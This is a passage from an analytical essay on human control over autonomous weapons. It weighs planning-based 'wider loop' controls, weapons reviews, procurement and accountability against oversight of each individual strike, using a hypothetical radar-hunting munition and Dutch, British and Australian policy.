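In phase 3, planners can look at the buildings around each fixed site and estimate how many people a strike might hurt. They don't know where the mobile radars will be, so they can only make an estimate for the whole search area. Suppose 5% of that area is close enough to homes for a strike there to endanger the people in them, and a radar is equally likely to be anywhere. Each strike then has a 5% chance of endangering people in their homes, but the chance that at least one of twelve strikes does so is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If the planners redraw the search area to leave out most of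 the homes and the 5% falls to 1%, the chance for twelve strikes drops to about 11%. Both figures are too low if enemy crews park beside houses for protection.

In phase 4, the commander approves the mission and sets its limits, and in phase 5 a unit refines the plan and launches the munitions. By then people have set all the mission parameters. Which radars the munitions hit, and in what order, depends on their sensors and software and on how the enemy crews move.

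Phase 6 is also harder than usual. A radar that stops transmitting may have been destroyed, or its crew may have switched it off. Ekelhof notes that civilian casualties are often not visible from the air and that finding them may require people on the ground. After this mission, investigators would first have to work out where the munitions had landed.

### An F-16 strike through cloud

On the ICRC's blog, Ekelhof describes a routine strike to show how little of this work falls to the person who releases the weapon. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain, using bombs that steer themselves to set coordinates by satellite navigation. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the exact aim point, a weapons recommendation and a weather forecast. The pilot also receives an estimate that the risk to civilians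 is low if the attack follows certain precautions.

The pilot flies to where the bombs can reach the compound. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release them, the pilot presses a switch, and the bombs guide themselves down. The pilot never sees the target because of the cloud. Because the risk to civilians is so low, the pilot may not have to ask for approval in flight. The pilot does not gather intelligence or carry out a legal analysis at any stage. In dynamic missions, Ekelhof adds, pilots may know even less, and sometimes do not know what kind of target they are attacking or why.

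This pilot resembles the person in Horowitz and Scharre's example who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Ekelhof answers that lawyers, intelligence staff and commanders have already made the important judgements, and that the pilot reasonably relies on them. She calls this "distributed control".

Ekelhof based the example on her research among practitioners and does not present it as a record of a particular attack. It is good evidence that militaries regard such missions as ordinary, which is enough to refute the idea that whoever fires a conventional weapon always judges the target personally. It does not show what share of strikes work this way, or how often the people who vet targets make mistakes.

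The F-16 strike also differs from the radar mission because somebody chose the compound, studied what was around it and fixed the coordinates. The pilot had little control over what the bombs hit, but the organisation had a great deal. In the radar mission, nobody in the organisation chose the mobile radar on the ridge. Ekelhof's example is therefore a good argument for looking beyond the pilot when judging whether people control a particular strike, but the argument is much weaker when nobody picked the target.

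Ekelhof's main descriptive claim is that many people share control over the use of force in modern armed forces. Whether shared control is enough to make an autonomous weapon acceptable is a normative question, and she doesn't say that it always is. She still thinks meaningful human control can help set the threshold of acceptable behaviour, and she warns that introducing autonomous technology carelessly could cause an unacceptable loss of control. To conclude that shared control is enough, one would also have to show that present practice is good enough and that planners decide as much when they send out an autonomous weapon as when they send out a bomb.

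Ekelhof also leaves self-defence out of her analysis, since crews under attack have no time for an elaborate targeting process. Her argument therefore gives little support to systems such as Phalanx and Patriot when they shoot down incoming missiles.

### Can good planning make the use of a weapon lawful?

Roorda defends the normative claim, at least as a matter of law. Roorda argues that no rule requires a weapon to tell civilians from soldiers or weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, which critics often say no machine can do. The law requires attacks to comply with it, and a commander can achieve this by being careful about where and when to use a fairly simple weapon. For example, a munition that can't tell a tank from a tractor may be lawful to use where there are no tractors.

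Roorda argues that every weapon has a last moment at which people can still influence its direct effects. This is the trigger pull for a rifle, some time after launch for a cruise missile that accepts new instructions in flight, and take-off for an aircraft that hunts for tanks by itself, possibly long before it fires. The person who lets the mission go past that point must be satisfied that its effects will be lawful. This depends on how much they know about the present situation, how the weapon will behave, what might change before it strikes, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and their orders require. If they aren't satisfied, they should continue planning or cancel the mission.

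Roorda notes the paradox that commanders may place more restrictions on a weapon because it is more sophisticated. Such a weapon may cope better with complicated surroundings, but its commander will find it harder to predict.

Roorda's description of the rules as "result oriented" is less convincing. Lawyers judge an attack by what the attackers could have expected and which precautions were feasible. NATO's doctrine, which Roorda quotes on this point, recognises that they do not judge it with hindsight. Some of these precautions are things people have to do, such as verifying the target and calling off an unlawful attack. A commander who launches a munition that nobody can recall has given up the chance to call off the attack, however good the planning was.

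The most useful evidence on whether earlier decisions save lives comes from Afghanistan. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that does work for the US Navy, reported that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused there resulted from mistaken identity. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper shot a farmer in a ditch after a firefight. These mistakes happened even though people made the final decision.

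From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan tried to reduce the number of decisions soldiers had to make in the heat of the moment. Planners looked for risks to civilians beforehand. They used surveillance to learn what normal daily life looked like in an area, so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake it for a threat. They also placed snipers in advance, which made troops less likely to need artillery or bombs. The force later caused fewer civilian casualties, and CNA found no apparent harm to its missions or to the safety of its own troops.

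Several things changed at once, so these figures cannot show how much any one measure contributed. The Afghan experience strongly supports adding better planning to human control of each strike. But soldiers still made the final decision, so nobody tested what happens when planning replaces that control.

CNA also found that remotely piloted drones in Afghanistan had a rate of civilian casualty incidents ten times that of crewed aircraft during the period it studied, despite the drones' excellent cameras and precise weapons. CNA blamed complicated command arrangements and poor sharing of information, and thought that the drones' technical qualities had made the forces using them complacent about targeting procedures. Even a capable weapon can be dangerous when the targeting process is badly run, which is a reason both to take the process seriously and to doubt that having one is enough.

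CNA recommended that governments pay less attention to who makes the final decision and more to how often weapons hit the wrong people. It suggested that if autonomous weapons made fewer such mistakes than other weapons, using them might count as one of the precautions the law requires.

### The Dutch "wider loop"

The Netherlands turned this way of thinking into policy. In 2015 its government asked for advice from two official bodies, the AIV on foreign affairs and the CAVV on public international law. Their report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), distinguished the narrow loop, in which the weapon selects and engages a target, from the wider loop, which is the whole targeting process, including the decision to use that weapon.

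The two bodies gave the Harpy as an example of a weapon that leaves people out of the narrow loop. They still considered such weapons compatible with meaningful human control, because people choose the type of target, the area and the period, and decide whether the weapon suits the situation. They saw no need for new law and advised against a moratorium. People would be "beyond the wider loop" only if a machine ran the entire process, from setting the military objective to deciding when and where to launch. The two bodies thought it unlikely that any state would want such a weapon.

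The government agreed. It explained in its reply, published in the records of the Eerste Kamer (the Dutch senate), that an autonomous weapon would go into action only after people had considered the targets, the choice of weapon and the possible civilian harm, and that people would assess the effects afterwards. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, however, the left-wing green party GroenLinks argued that the government should insist on people being at least "on the loop", able to watch the weapon and step in.

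Ekelhof, Roorda and the Dutch bodies did not work independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Ekelhof attended the committee's meetings as an observer, the committee cited Roorda for its outline of the targeting process, and Roorda had thanked Ekelhof for comments. CNA also cited Ekelhof, but its evidence from Afghanistan was its own.

AIV and CAVV changed their position considerably in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), an update the government had requested. They stopped describing control in terms of loops, which they said had not helped the international talks. They kept their broad view of control and extended it back to the design and purchase of weapons, with responsibility spread over many people. The more autonomous a weapon is, they argued, the earlier in the process people need to exercise control. But they also called for an explicit ban on fully autonomous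 weapons, which they defined as level 5, the most autonomous level on the five-level scale of Sharkey, Amoroso and Tamburrini.

The two bodies adopted their critics' five-level scale but did not apply it consistently to the Harpy, the weapon they had used as their own example in 2015. A Harpy searching for radars appears to be a clear case of level 5, since it picks and attacks targets according to goals that people set beforehand, and on the scale that mission would be unlawful. Yet the 2022 advice lists the Harpy among "partially autonomous" weapons, a category it takes from a French defence ethics committee, on the grounds that such weapons cannot rewrite their own criteria or begin using lethal force without human intervention. Under that classification, the Netherlands could buy the munitions and regulate their use.

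### Limits on the weapon, the environment and the user

If planners are to control a weapon after launch, they have to turn their decisions into limits that will still hold when it strikes. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC set out a scheme for doing this. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sorted the possible measures into three groups:

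- **Limits on the weapon** restrict its tasks and types of target, how long and over what area it operates, and the scale of its effects. They also include mechanisms that shut it down.
- **Limits on the environment** confine the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians away while it operates.
- **Human-machine interaction** allows people to supervise the weapon and intervene.

The radar mission relies mainly on the first group. Suppose a planner ends the search area at the edge of a town, and the munitions take off at nine in the morning. At two in the afternoon, a munition detects a radar inside the town and flies on without attacking. The planner's earlier decision still applied, without anyone making a new one, because the munition could check its position against the boundary.

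A munition can apply a limit only if it can detect when that limit has been reached. If it has only a clock, a navigation system and a list of emission patterns, a planner can stop it from attacking after three o'clock, outside a set area, or at any emitter that is not on the list. The planner can't program it to leave a radar alone when a bus has stopped next to it, because nothing on board detects buses. The limits built into a munition are therefore much cruder than the judgement a person could make by looking at the scene.

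Shortening the mission helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. A lorry carrying a radar at 30 km/h can cross the 20 km square in forty minutes. Even if the commander cuts the search from six hours to two, the radars and the traffic around them have time to move far from where the planners last saw them.

The second and third groups can make up for what the munition fails to detect. If soldiers have closed every road into the area, the munition may not need to recognise a bus. Where nobody can keep civilians out, a person watching through a camera could see the bus and call off the strike. AIV and CAVV drew on this scheme in 2022. They would accept more autonomy at sea or wherever forces can keep civilians away, and less in a city. They also wanted weapons to deactivate themselves if they go beyond the planned time or area, and operators to be able to watch remotely and intervene.

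They did not offer a formula for deciding how many hours or square kilometres are too many, and neither did SIPRI and the ICRC. There may not be one, since six hours over an empty sea may endanger fewer civilians than ten minutes over a market. But without figures, two governments can accept the scheme and still disagree about the radar mission.

### The objection about civilians

In their 2019 report *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the wider loop as too permissive. They accept that planning can provide much of the control when the targets are known and mapped. But they argue that it helps little when a weapon searches for targets of opportunity, because the weapon then has "humanly unrestrained autonomy" after launch.

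Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this most serious when civilians are present. A state owes civilians a duty of care, which it can fulfil only through people who are able to affect what happens. Once those people can no longer influence the weapon, nobody can act on the duty, even though it still applies. Loitering makes this worse because the conditions that justified the launch may have disappeared by the time the weapon strikes. They also cite the ICRC, which argued in 2019 that human control "in the wider loop" did not adequately capture what IHL requires.

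A defender of the Dutch view can fairly object to the word "unrestrained". In 2015, AIV and CAVV stressed human limits on target type, time and area, and warned that control decreases as a weapon searches for longer, over a wider area or among more civilians. They held that a commander should not use an autonomous weapon in a situation for which it is unsuited, and would be accountable for doing so. The targeting process also protects civilians partly by stopping missions before they start. If the radar mission covered inhabited country, a well-run process might well reject it at phase 3 because planners could not sensibly estimate civilian harm.

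This is a good reply, but it depends entirely on the limits placed on the mission. People are in the wider loop of every mission that a commander orders, even a reckless one. In a week-long search for vehicles over a crowded city, a person would still set the objective, choose the weapon and approve the launch. The two bodies did not expect any state to want a weapon that left people outside the wider loop, so their test would rule out almost nothing. The test becomes useful only once someone adds limits strict enough to forbid the search over the city.

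Even strict limits only partly answer the objection. If an enemy crew parks its radar beside a block of flats in the fourth hour, a commander who foresaw that risk at launch can do nothing about it without a working link to the munitions. One solution is to send the munitions for only a few minutes, over ground that someone is already watching. But that person could often be given a way to stop the strike too, and a commander who does not provide one would need a reason, such as enemy jamming.

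## Political, strategic and legal controls on the use of force

Many of the wider controls on lawful use are separate from the targeting of any particular attack. Political and strategic controls determine whether a state uses force, for what purpose, and which decisions its leaders keep for themselves. Legal controls limit which weapons troops may use and what they may attack. Institutional controls, such as testing, training and investigation, are meant to ensure that equipment works, that people know how to use it, and that someone answers for mistakes.

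| Control | When it operates | A mistake it can prevent | A mistake it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to use force | Before a war, and when its aims change | An unlawful war | A bad strike in a lawful war |
| Authority reserved to senior leaders | Before certain grave or sensitive attacks | A junior officer's rash decision | A leader's decision based on false information |
| Weapons review | During development and purchase | Adopting a weapon too inaccurate for any lawful use | Using a good weapon in the wrong place |
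| Rules of engagement | Before an operation, with changes as it goes on | An attack on a kind of target the government has ruled out | An attack that fits the rules but rests on wrong facts |
| No-strike list | Before planning, with regular updates | A strike on a known hospital | A strike on a clinic that opened yesterday |
| Legal adviser | During planning, and sometimes during an attack | A commander's misreading of the law | An error in the facts the adviser receives |
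| Procurement and testing | Often years before use | Buying a munition with a fault that shows up in trials | A fault that appears only in conditions nobody tested |
| Training | Before deployment | Misuse by people who don't know the weapon's limits | A fault the instructors don't know about |
| Command responsibility and investigation | After a strike, though fear of punishment may make people careful beforehand | A repeat of the same mistake | The first mistake, if nobody expected it |

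### Decisions that leaders keep for themselves

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Political leaders judge whether their case meets that test. Hughes (2020) points out in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, a doctoral thesis on autonomous weapons, that when a government enters an armed conflict, the rules on targeting also begin to apply.

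War aims further limit what commanders may do. A government that goes to war only to drive an invader out of one province might forbid strikes near the enemy's capital, even on lawful targets, to keep the war from spreading. The radar mission could then be allowed in one valley and forbidden in another, even with the same munitions. However, a good cause does not justify a disproportionate strike, because proportionality depends on the military advantage of the attack, not on the importance of winning the war.

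In the 2020 UNIDIR framework by Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli, decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels of command influence one another. Limits set at a higher level work only if people pass them down correctly. If politicians rule out strikes "near the capital", operational staff have to turn that into a distance, say 50 kilometres, and the tactical unit has to load the boundary into the munitions. A mistake at either step makes the limit ineffective.

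Leaders can keep the most serious decisions for themselves, and nuclear weapons are the extreme case. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no means of verification and covers only the decision itself. American policy was already broader. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which *Principles into Practice* quotes, committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. The word "informing" matters because a president who receives a false warning of attack could have full control of the decision and still start a nuclear war by mistake.

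The Lima statement is unusually clear about what people must control, because using nuclear weapons is a rare decision that a government can leave to one leader. No president could personally decide on each of the thousands of strikes in a conventional air campaign, so leaders have to rely on general limits instead. They can also require senior officials to approve certain weapons systems rather than individual attacks, as the American directive on autonomy in weapons does.

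### What a weapons review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI report (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), calls effective legal reviews a potent safeguard against weapons that nobody can use lawfully.

A review typically goes through these steps:

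1. The reviewer asks whether any treaty that binds the state bans the weapon outright, as one does for chemical weapons.
2. The reviewer considers the weapon's nature. It fails if it inevitably causes unnecessary suffering, for example, or if nobody can direct it at a military objective.
3. The reviewer looks at how the armed forces intend to use the weapon, then rejects it, approves it, or approves it with conditions, such as a ban on using it near airports.

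None of these steps concerns a particular strike. Proportionality depends on the circumstances at the time and place of an attack, and the review may take place years earlier. The reviewer also cannot require every possible use to be lawful. No rifle would pass that test, since a soldier can always shoot a civilian with it. The reviewer can therefore establish only that the weapon has lawful uses and try to restrict it to them.

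Suppose tests show that the radar-hunting munition recognises 99% of hostile radars and mistakes 1% of civilian ones for hostile. In an area with ten of each, about 1% of the radars it accepts as targets will be civilian. On a busy coast with ten hostile radars and 500 civilian ones, mostly on boats, the figure rises to about 34%. The test results are the same in both cases, so whether the munition is safe enough to use depends on where the commander sends it.

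Autonomous weapons also need different tests. For an ordinary weapon, testers mainly measure how often it hits what the user aimed at. Hughes proposes that they also measure how accurately an autonomous weapon recognises targets, and that reviewers apply some of the targeting rules they would normally leave to commanders. Article 36 allows this because it does not prescribe how to carry out a review. Sanders (2024), in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, adds that reviewers may have to check whether the weapon can abort a strike when something else appears in the area its warhead would damage. Reviewers also need a pass mark, and Sanders says that setting it is a policy decision. Two governments could therefore reach different conclusions from the same test results.

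### What software updates do to a completed review

A review covers the version of the weapon that the reviewer examined. An update that only changes the layout of the operator's screen may not affect the legal conclusions. But if the manufacturer adds forty emission patterns to the munition's library, the munition will attack things it didn't attack during the tests. Retraining an image-recognition program is harder to judge, because it can change how the weapon classifies any object, including objects it used to classify correctly. A weapon that keeps learning in the field has no fixed version to review, and two such weapons from the same factory may come to behave differently.

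Hughes proposes that developers ensure the weapon can't relearn or reprogram the legally critical parts of its code. This would work well for a time limit or a boundary on a map, but it is harder for target recognition in a neural network, where no separate piece of code distinguishes a tank from a tractor.

The treaty gives little guidance on updates. Goussac and Boulanin note that Article 36 applies only to "new" weapons, means and methods of warfare, and defines none of these terms. It is unclear how much an update must change a weapon before it counts as new again. A program that recommends targets to officers may go unreviewed if a government decides that it is not a weapon, means or method of warfare.

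Fast development makes the problem worse. Representatives of the American defence companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI firms measure their product timelines in weeks or months. Goussac and Boulanin write that in Ukraine an advantage gained from AI can disappear within months as the enemy adapts. If a supplier updates a weapon monthly and a review takes three months, the supplier will have released three more versions by the time lawyers clear one.

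An article in the ILA Reporter, an international law publication, suggests that reviews of autonomous weapons may need constant revision throughout a weapon's life. The UK government's 2024 *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* also calls for assurance to cover any later change to the system, its use or its intended environment. A change of environment is easy to overlook, but software that is safe in a desert may be dangerous on a busy coast. States could make the work manageable by deciding in advance which changes require a full review and by rerunning the original tests on every version.

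Few states appear to conduct reviews. Researchers have usually put the number known to have a regular procedure at about twenty or fewer, although 174 states have joined the protocol. The true figure may be higher, because the protocol doesn't require states to publish their reviews. The United States has not joined but still reviews its weapons, and the US government (2019) told the Geneva talks that such reviews were essential to implementing IHL. Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, told Parliament in 2022 that serving military lawyers carry out Britain's reviews. The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, proposed in a 2017 discussion paper that states strengthen their reviews to assess whether a weapon allows meaningful human control.

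### Rules of engagement, no-strike lists and legal advice

Rules of engagement are orders on when, where and against whom troops may use force. They can be stricter than the law but can't permit what the law forbids. For example, a government might allow strikes on an air-defence radar only if it has guided a missile within the past hour.

An experienced soldier can interpret a rule such as "fire only if you are sure the target is hostile", but for an autonomous munition someone has to translate that rule into settings before launch, such as how closely a signal must match the stored pattern. Sanders expects rules for AI-enabled weapons to need more detail than those for other weapons, including which uses commanders may authorise. Even correct rules do not prevent mistakes when the information is wrong, and the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado was following its rules of engagement.

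No-strike lists record the locations of hospitals, schools and other places that troops must not attack. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people, although the hospital was on the US military's list. According to the American investigation, the crew had taken off without the list and mistook the hospital for another building. Headquarters staff received the target's coordinates shortly before the attack but didn't notice that they matched an entry on the list.

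A munition might do better than the gunship's crew here, because software can compare its position with every protected area on a list in a fraction of a second. The check is reliable only if someone has loaded the latest list and the munition's navigation is accurate.

Additional Protocol I also requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. Advisers can question a plan's legal reasoning, but the commander decides. They are most useful when there is time to consult them. A ship's crew with ten seconds to stop a missile has to rely on legal advice that shaped its orders days or weeks earlier.

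### Buying, testing and training

Procurement is the process by which armed forces choose and buy equipment. During it, they settle many questions about human control before a commander sees the weapon, including whether the munition will have a recall link, what its operator will see, and what records it will keep. If they leave out the link to save money, rules of engagement cannot restore it. In inviting delegates at the Geneva talks to an event about the Goussac and Boulanin report, SIPRI (2026) described procurement as the phase in which these requirements for people and machines are set.

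Goussac and Boulanin want buyers to ask whether they need AI for the task, be able to test suppliers' claims independently, and make clear who is responsible for each purchasing decision. The contract determines what the supplier has to deliver and prove. A government that asks for an "accurate" munition will have trouble rejecting one that confuses airport radars with military ones. It has a much better case for doing so if the contract sets a maximum error rate and describes the conditions in which testers will measure it.

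Training can teach operators only the limits that testing has revealed, and testing may miss some. If a munition makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, but only in conditions like those of the trials. Engineers often cannot explain why a machine-learning system failed, which makes it harder to predict where it will fail next.

Governments are also trying to buy faster. The US Replicator initiative, launched in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Ukrainian units can buy directly from Brave1, a state-run online marketplace with more than 1,000 products. Technologies sold there reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, but little information is available about how this review works. Ukraine has a reason to hurry, since Russian jamming cuts the links that remotely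 controlled drones depend on.

Goussac and Boulanin think governments can use these reforms to build in better controls, for example by testing each version and consulting suppliers early. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that it is still hard to establish how states apply their commitments on responsible AI when they buy weapons faster. They show which decisions are made during procurement, but not how often governments use it to reject or redesign a dangerous weapon.

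### Who answers for a mistake

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing war crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If its operator never meant to hit civilians, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Commanders can still be liable for their own orders, for instance if they knowingly send a munition into a town where it cannot distinguish military radars from civilian ones.

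The UK government uses the broader term "command accountability" and insists that spreading control across a weapon's life does not shift this accountability to developers. Developers have to give commanders a system they can rely on, while commanders and trained operators answer for using it. Hughes would go further and make weapons reviewers potentially liable. He takes this idea from the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn and calls it "procurement responsibility". A reviewer who approved the radar munition without testing it on civilian radars might have to answer for the result.

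Punishing someone for a mistake also doesn't show how to avoid the next one, which takes an investigation and evidence. A munition that explodes on impact destroys its own records, so investigators may never learn why it selected its target unless it transmitted its data beforehand. The buyer therefore has to consider data transmission when ordering the munition.

Investigations also take time. The two Patriot shootdowns were only eleven days apart, so the British inquiry, whose summary appeared in 2004, came too late to help the second pilot, although it could help later crews.

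### Australia's "System of Control"

Australia presented all these measures as a single system in a paper for the Geneva talks in 2019. Sanders, a former legal officer in the Australian Army, describes a model with nine stages. It starts with the government's strategic priorities and includes testing, a legal review before the weapon enters service, rules of engagement and targeting directives. After each operation, an evaluation feeds lessons back into the other stages.

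Even a soldier's rifle goes through such a system. The government decides to buy that model, testers check how it performs, and lawyers confirm that soldiers can use it lawfully. The army trains soldiers to handle it and gives them orders on when they may fire.

The rifle example is easy to understand, but it leaves out the most disputed part, because a soldier still looks at someone and decides whether to shoot. On Sanders's reading, the Australian approach does not necessarily require direct human control at that point. With suitable design and limits on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes without human intervention after launch. If nobody could adequately assess proportionality beforehand, an earlier control might prevent the weapon from striking at all.

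Sanders supports the model but thinks its main strengths can become weaknesses. Armed forces can adopt it easily because it largely describes what they already do, but for the same reason they could adopt it superficially and change nothing. Because the model covers the whole life of a weapon, lawyers and engineers can deal with problems early, but everyone involved may also assume that legal compliance is somebody else's job. Sanders calls the model a useful scaffold and says Australia still has to specify the legal standards at each stage.

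Australia's current policy keeps the layered approach and extends it to AI throughout the defence organisation. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires AI to be used lawfully and in line with a set of values. According to the department's summary, these values include individual accountability, explainability and reliability, and controls must be proportionate to the risk. Defence Connect's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* quotes the department's description of those controls as "layers of policies, processes, training and procedures".

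The policy concerns AI, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs. A munition that checks radar pulses against a fixed list may not meet that definition, although it is an autonomous weapon. It would still need a weapons review, but the rest of the policy might not apply.

The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* calls for fixed points at which a human must review the recommendations of AI decision-support systems before anyone acts on them. This would add a required check to a policy that otherwise leaves much to officials' judgement of risk. Australia has not joined the 42 states that made a joint statement in favour of meaningful human control in September 2025, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

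### Britain's "touchpoints"

Britain had presented a similar idea in August 2018 in its paper *Human Machine Touchpoints*. The touchpoints are the occasions during a weapon's development and use when people can influence what it does. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* explains that the chair of the Geneva talks had already drawn a diagram of possible phases of control: research and development; testing and review; deployment, command and control; and use and abort. The British paper added national policy to these phases.

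Like the Australian model, the touchpoints cover far more than the final decision to strike. "Use and abort" is one of them, but its role varies from weapon to weapon. The group Article 36 warned in its *Letter to the UK government* that the British view of control might focus disproportionately on early research and development.

Moyes (2020), in *From "pink eyed terminators" to a clear-eyed response*, was more positive. He found useful detail on human control scattered through British statements and thought it could be the basis for an international approach. In his view, the government obscured this by insisting that existing law was enough.

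The British government's 2024 submission to the UN uses language closer to that of its critics. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" that results in meaningful human control. The government also promises not to develop "fully autonomous" weapons, which it defines as those that operate without such involvement or outside human responsibility. The promise therefore depends on what the government considers appropriate. If it decided that a well-planned launch was enough human involvement for the radar mission, the munitions would not count as fully autonomous, even though nobody would approve their targets.

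Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* made the same criticism of an earlier British policy, that it failed to mention control over how long and over what area a weapon operates, or the need to understand its target profiles. The 2024 submission does mention time and the physical environment, but only as factors that shape human involvement, so a commander could consider both and still let a weapon operate for six hours across 400 square kilometres.

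Britain has since taken further steps to apply its principles. A Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 covers every defence project that includes AI, and each of the ministry's commands has named a senior officer for responsible AI. A year later the ministry launched a trial platform for testing AI models against its benchmarks. The ministry also wants a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to cut the time between detecting a target and striking it from hours to minutes. Its new procurement model limits digital programmes to three years and, as Goussac and Boulanin observe, does not specify how the commitment to responsible AI will affect purchases.

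The two countries differ more in emphasis than in what they would permit. Britain has accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" and stresses that commanders remain accountable. The Australian model is more useful for working out which legal standard applies at each stage. Neither country has published a general limit that would determine whether the radar mission may go ahead.

### When layers add up

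Hughes drew on the British paper to argue that four "layers of control" surround an autonomous weapon, each reducing what it can do until only lawful and useful actions remain. Politicians exercise political control by deciding which conflicts the weapon may enter. Procurement teams and reviewers decide which uses to approve. Developers exercise technical control by choosing the features that mark something as a target. Commanders have tactical control over where, when and against what they send the weapon.

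Hughes uses an example from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword to show how a limit can be built into a machine. A golf cart with satellite navigation can stop working when someone drives it onto the green, so the driver doesn't need to know or care about the rule. Developers could likewise prevent a munition from striking outside its area.

The conclusion that only lawful actions will remain holds only if the people in the different layers have together foreseen every unlawful one. Developers can easily get a target profile wrong. Hughes compares their work with the American practice of choosing people for drone strikes by their behaviour, and cites the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who found that only five of the fourteen criteria in use were lawful. Tighter limits on area and time can reduce the damage from a bad profile, but the weapon will still attack any civilian it finds who fits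 the profile.

A further layer helps less if it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If their failures are independent, only 0.1% of faults get past all three, and a fourth check would reduce that to 0.01%. But if half of the faults each check misses come from errors in a radar signal library that all three use, about 5% of all faults get past them, fifty times as many. A fourth check that used the same library would make almost no difference.

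In the radar mission, the reviewer, the testers and the planners might all trust a library in which an airport's radar looks like a military one. A no-strike list based on maps would probably prevent a strike on the airport's radar, because the people who compiled the list used different information. But the list would fail too if the civilian radar were on a lorry and appeared on no map.

People's trust in one another can make failures less independent. The Patriot crews were a poor check on their computer because the US Army had trained them to trust it. Sanders's warning about diffused accountability also applies here. A reviewer who expects commanders to be careful may approve a doubtful munition, and the commander may then take the approval as proof that it is safe. Both would probably check more thoroughly if they believed nobody else would.

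Defence ministries can have testers collect their own radar signals instead of using the manufacturer's. They can also give someone outside the programme the job of finding faults and the power to stop the programme. But even independent checks made before launch will miss a radar that moves into a town afterwards.

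## Whether wider controls can replace control of each attack

Defenders of the wider controls accept that checks made before launch will miss some later changes. They argue that a state which reviews its munitions, trains its crews, plans carefully and investigates mistakes has still done what the law requires, even if nobody oversees the individual strikes. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

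1. IHL requires lawful results and human responsibility.
2. IHL does not prescribe any particular form of human control.
3. Wider lawful-use controls can secure both lawful results and human responsibility.
4. Engagement-level control is therefore optional.

Roorda, the Dutch advisory bodies (in 2015) and Sanders (in interpreting the Australian model) all come close to this argument, but none makes it in exactly this form.

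Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too broad. If wider controls can secure lawful results on some missions, engagement-level control is optional on those missions. A commander who wants to send munitions over a particular valley needs to know whether the wider controls are enough there.

### The duties of attackers

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines an attack, and Article 57 sets out the duties to take precautions, most of which fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. According to Sari, most states now take a broader view. The British military manual applies the duties to everyone from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, provided they have some discretion over how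 to carry out the attack. In the radar mission, the commander who draws the search area has that discretion, and so would an operator who could recall a munition. Without such an operator, the duties fall entirely on people who have finished their work before a munition finds anything.

The drafters considered requiring attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military objectives. Britain objected that this would be an unrealistic absolute obligation, and the conference settled on "everything feasible". An attacker who does everything feasible to avoid killing civilians can therefore kill some without breaking the law, and an attacker who checks nothing can break the law even if the target turns out to be an enemy radar. IHL requires people to make certain efforts for each attack, rather than to achieve lawful results, and a low average rate of mistakes does not prove that they made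 those efforts.

The duty to verify also continues until the strike. In an example from the British manual, an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere. Staff therefore have to keep reviewing their target lists.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack arises under Article 57 only "if it becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. Commanders would be rewarded for not looking if they could argue that the duty never arose because nobody was watching the munitions, and that is hard to reconcile with a duty to do everything feasible. On the ICRC's view that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, the duty to cancel applies for as long as the munitions are searching, which could be six hours.

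### When the law requires a person to check the target

In *Defending the Boundary*, Brehm (2017) wrote that no rule of international law specifically prohibited or restricted autonomy in weapons. A treaty could change that, but the ICRC (2026) reported with regret that the CCW's review conference in November 2026 failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

Sari argues that the existing rules do not reserve target verification for people either. Article 57 identifies who has the duty but does not specify what tools they may use. Some lawyers disagree because the Protocol requires attackers to presume that someone is a civilian in case of doubt. Damian Copeland, for example, thinks that words such as "doubt" clearly refer to human thinking. Sari replies that a machine can apply this presumption by holding its fire whenever its confidence in a match falls below a set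 level. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti go much further, arguing that the law requires attackers to exercise discretion, that automated systems cannot do so, and that autonomous weapons are therefore unlawful. Neither the ICRC nor most states accept that conclusion.

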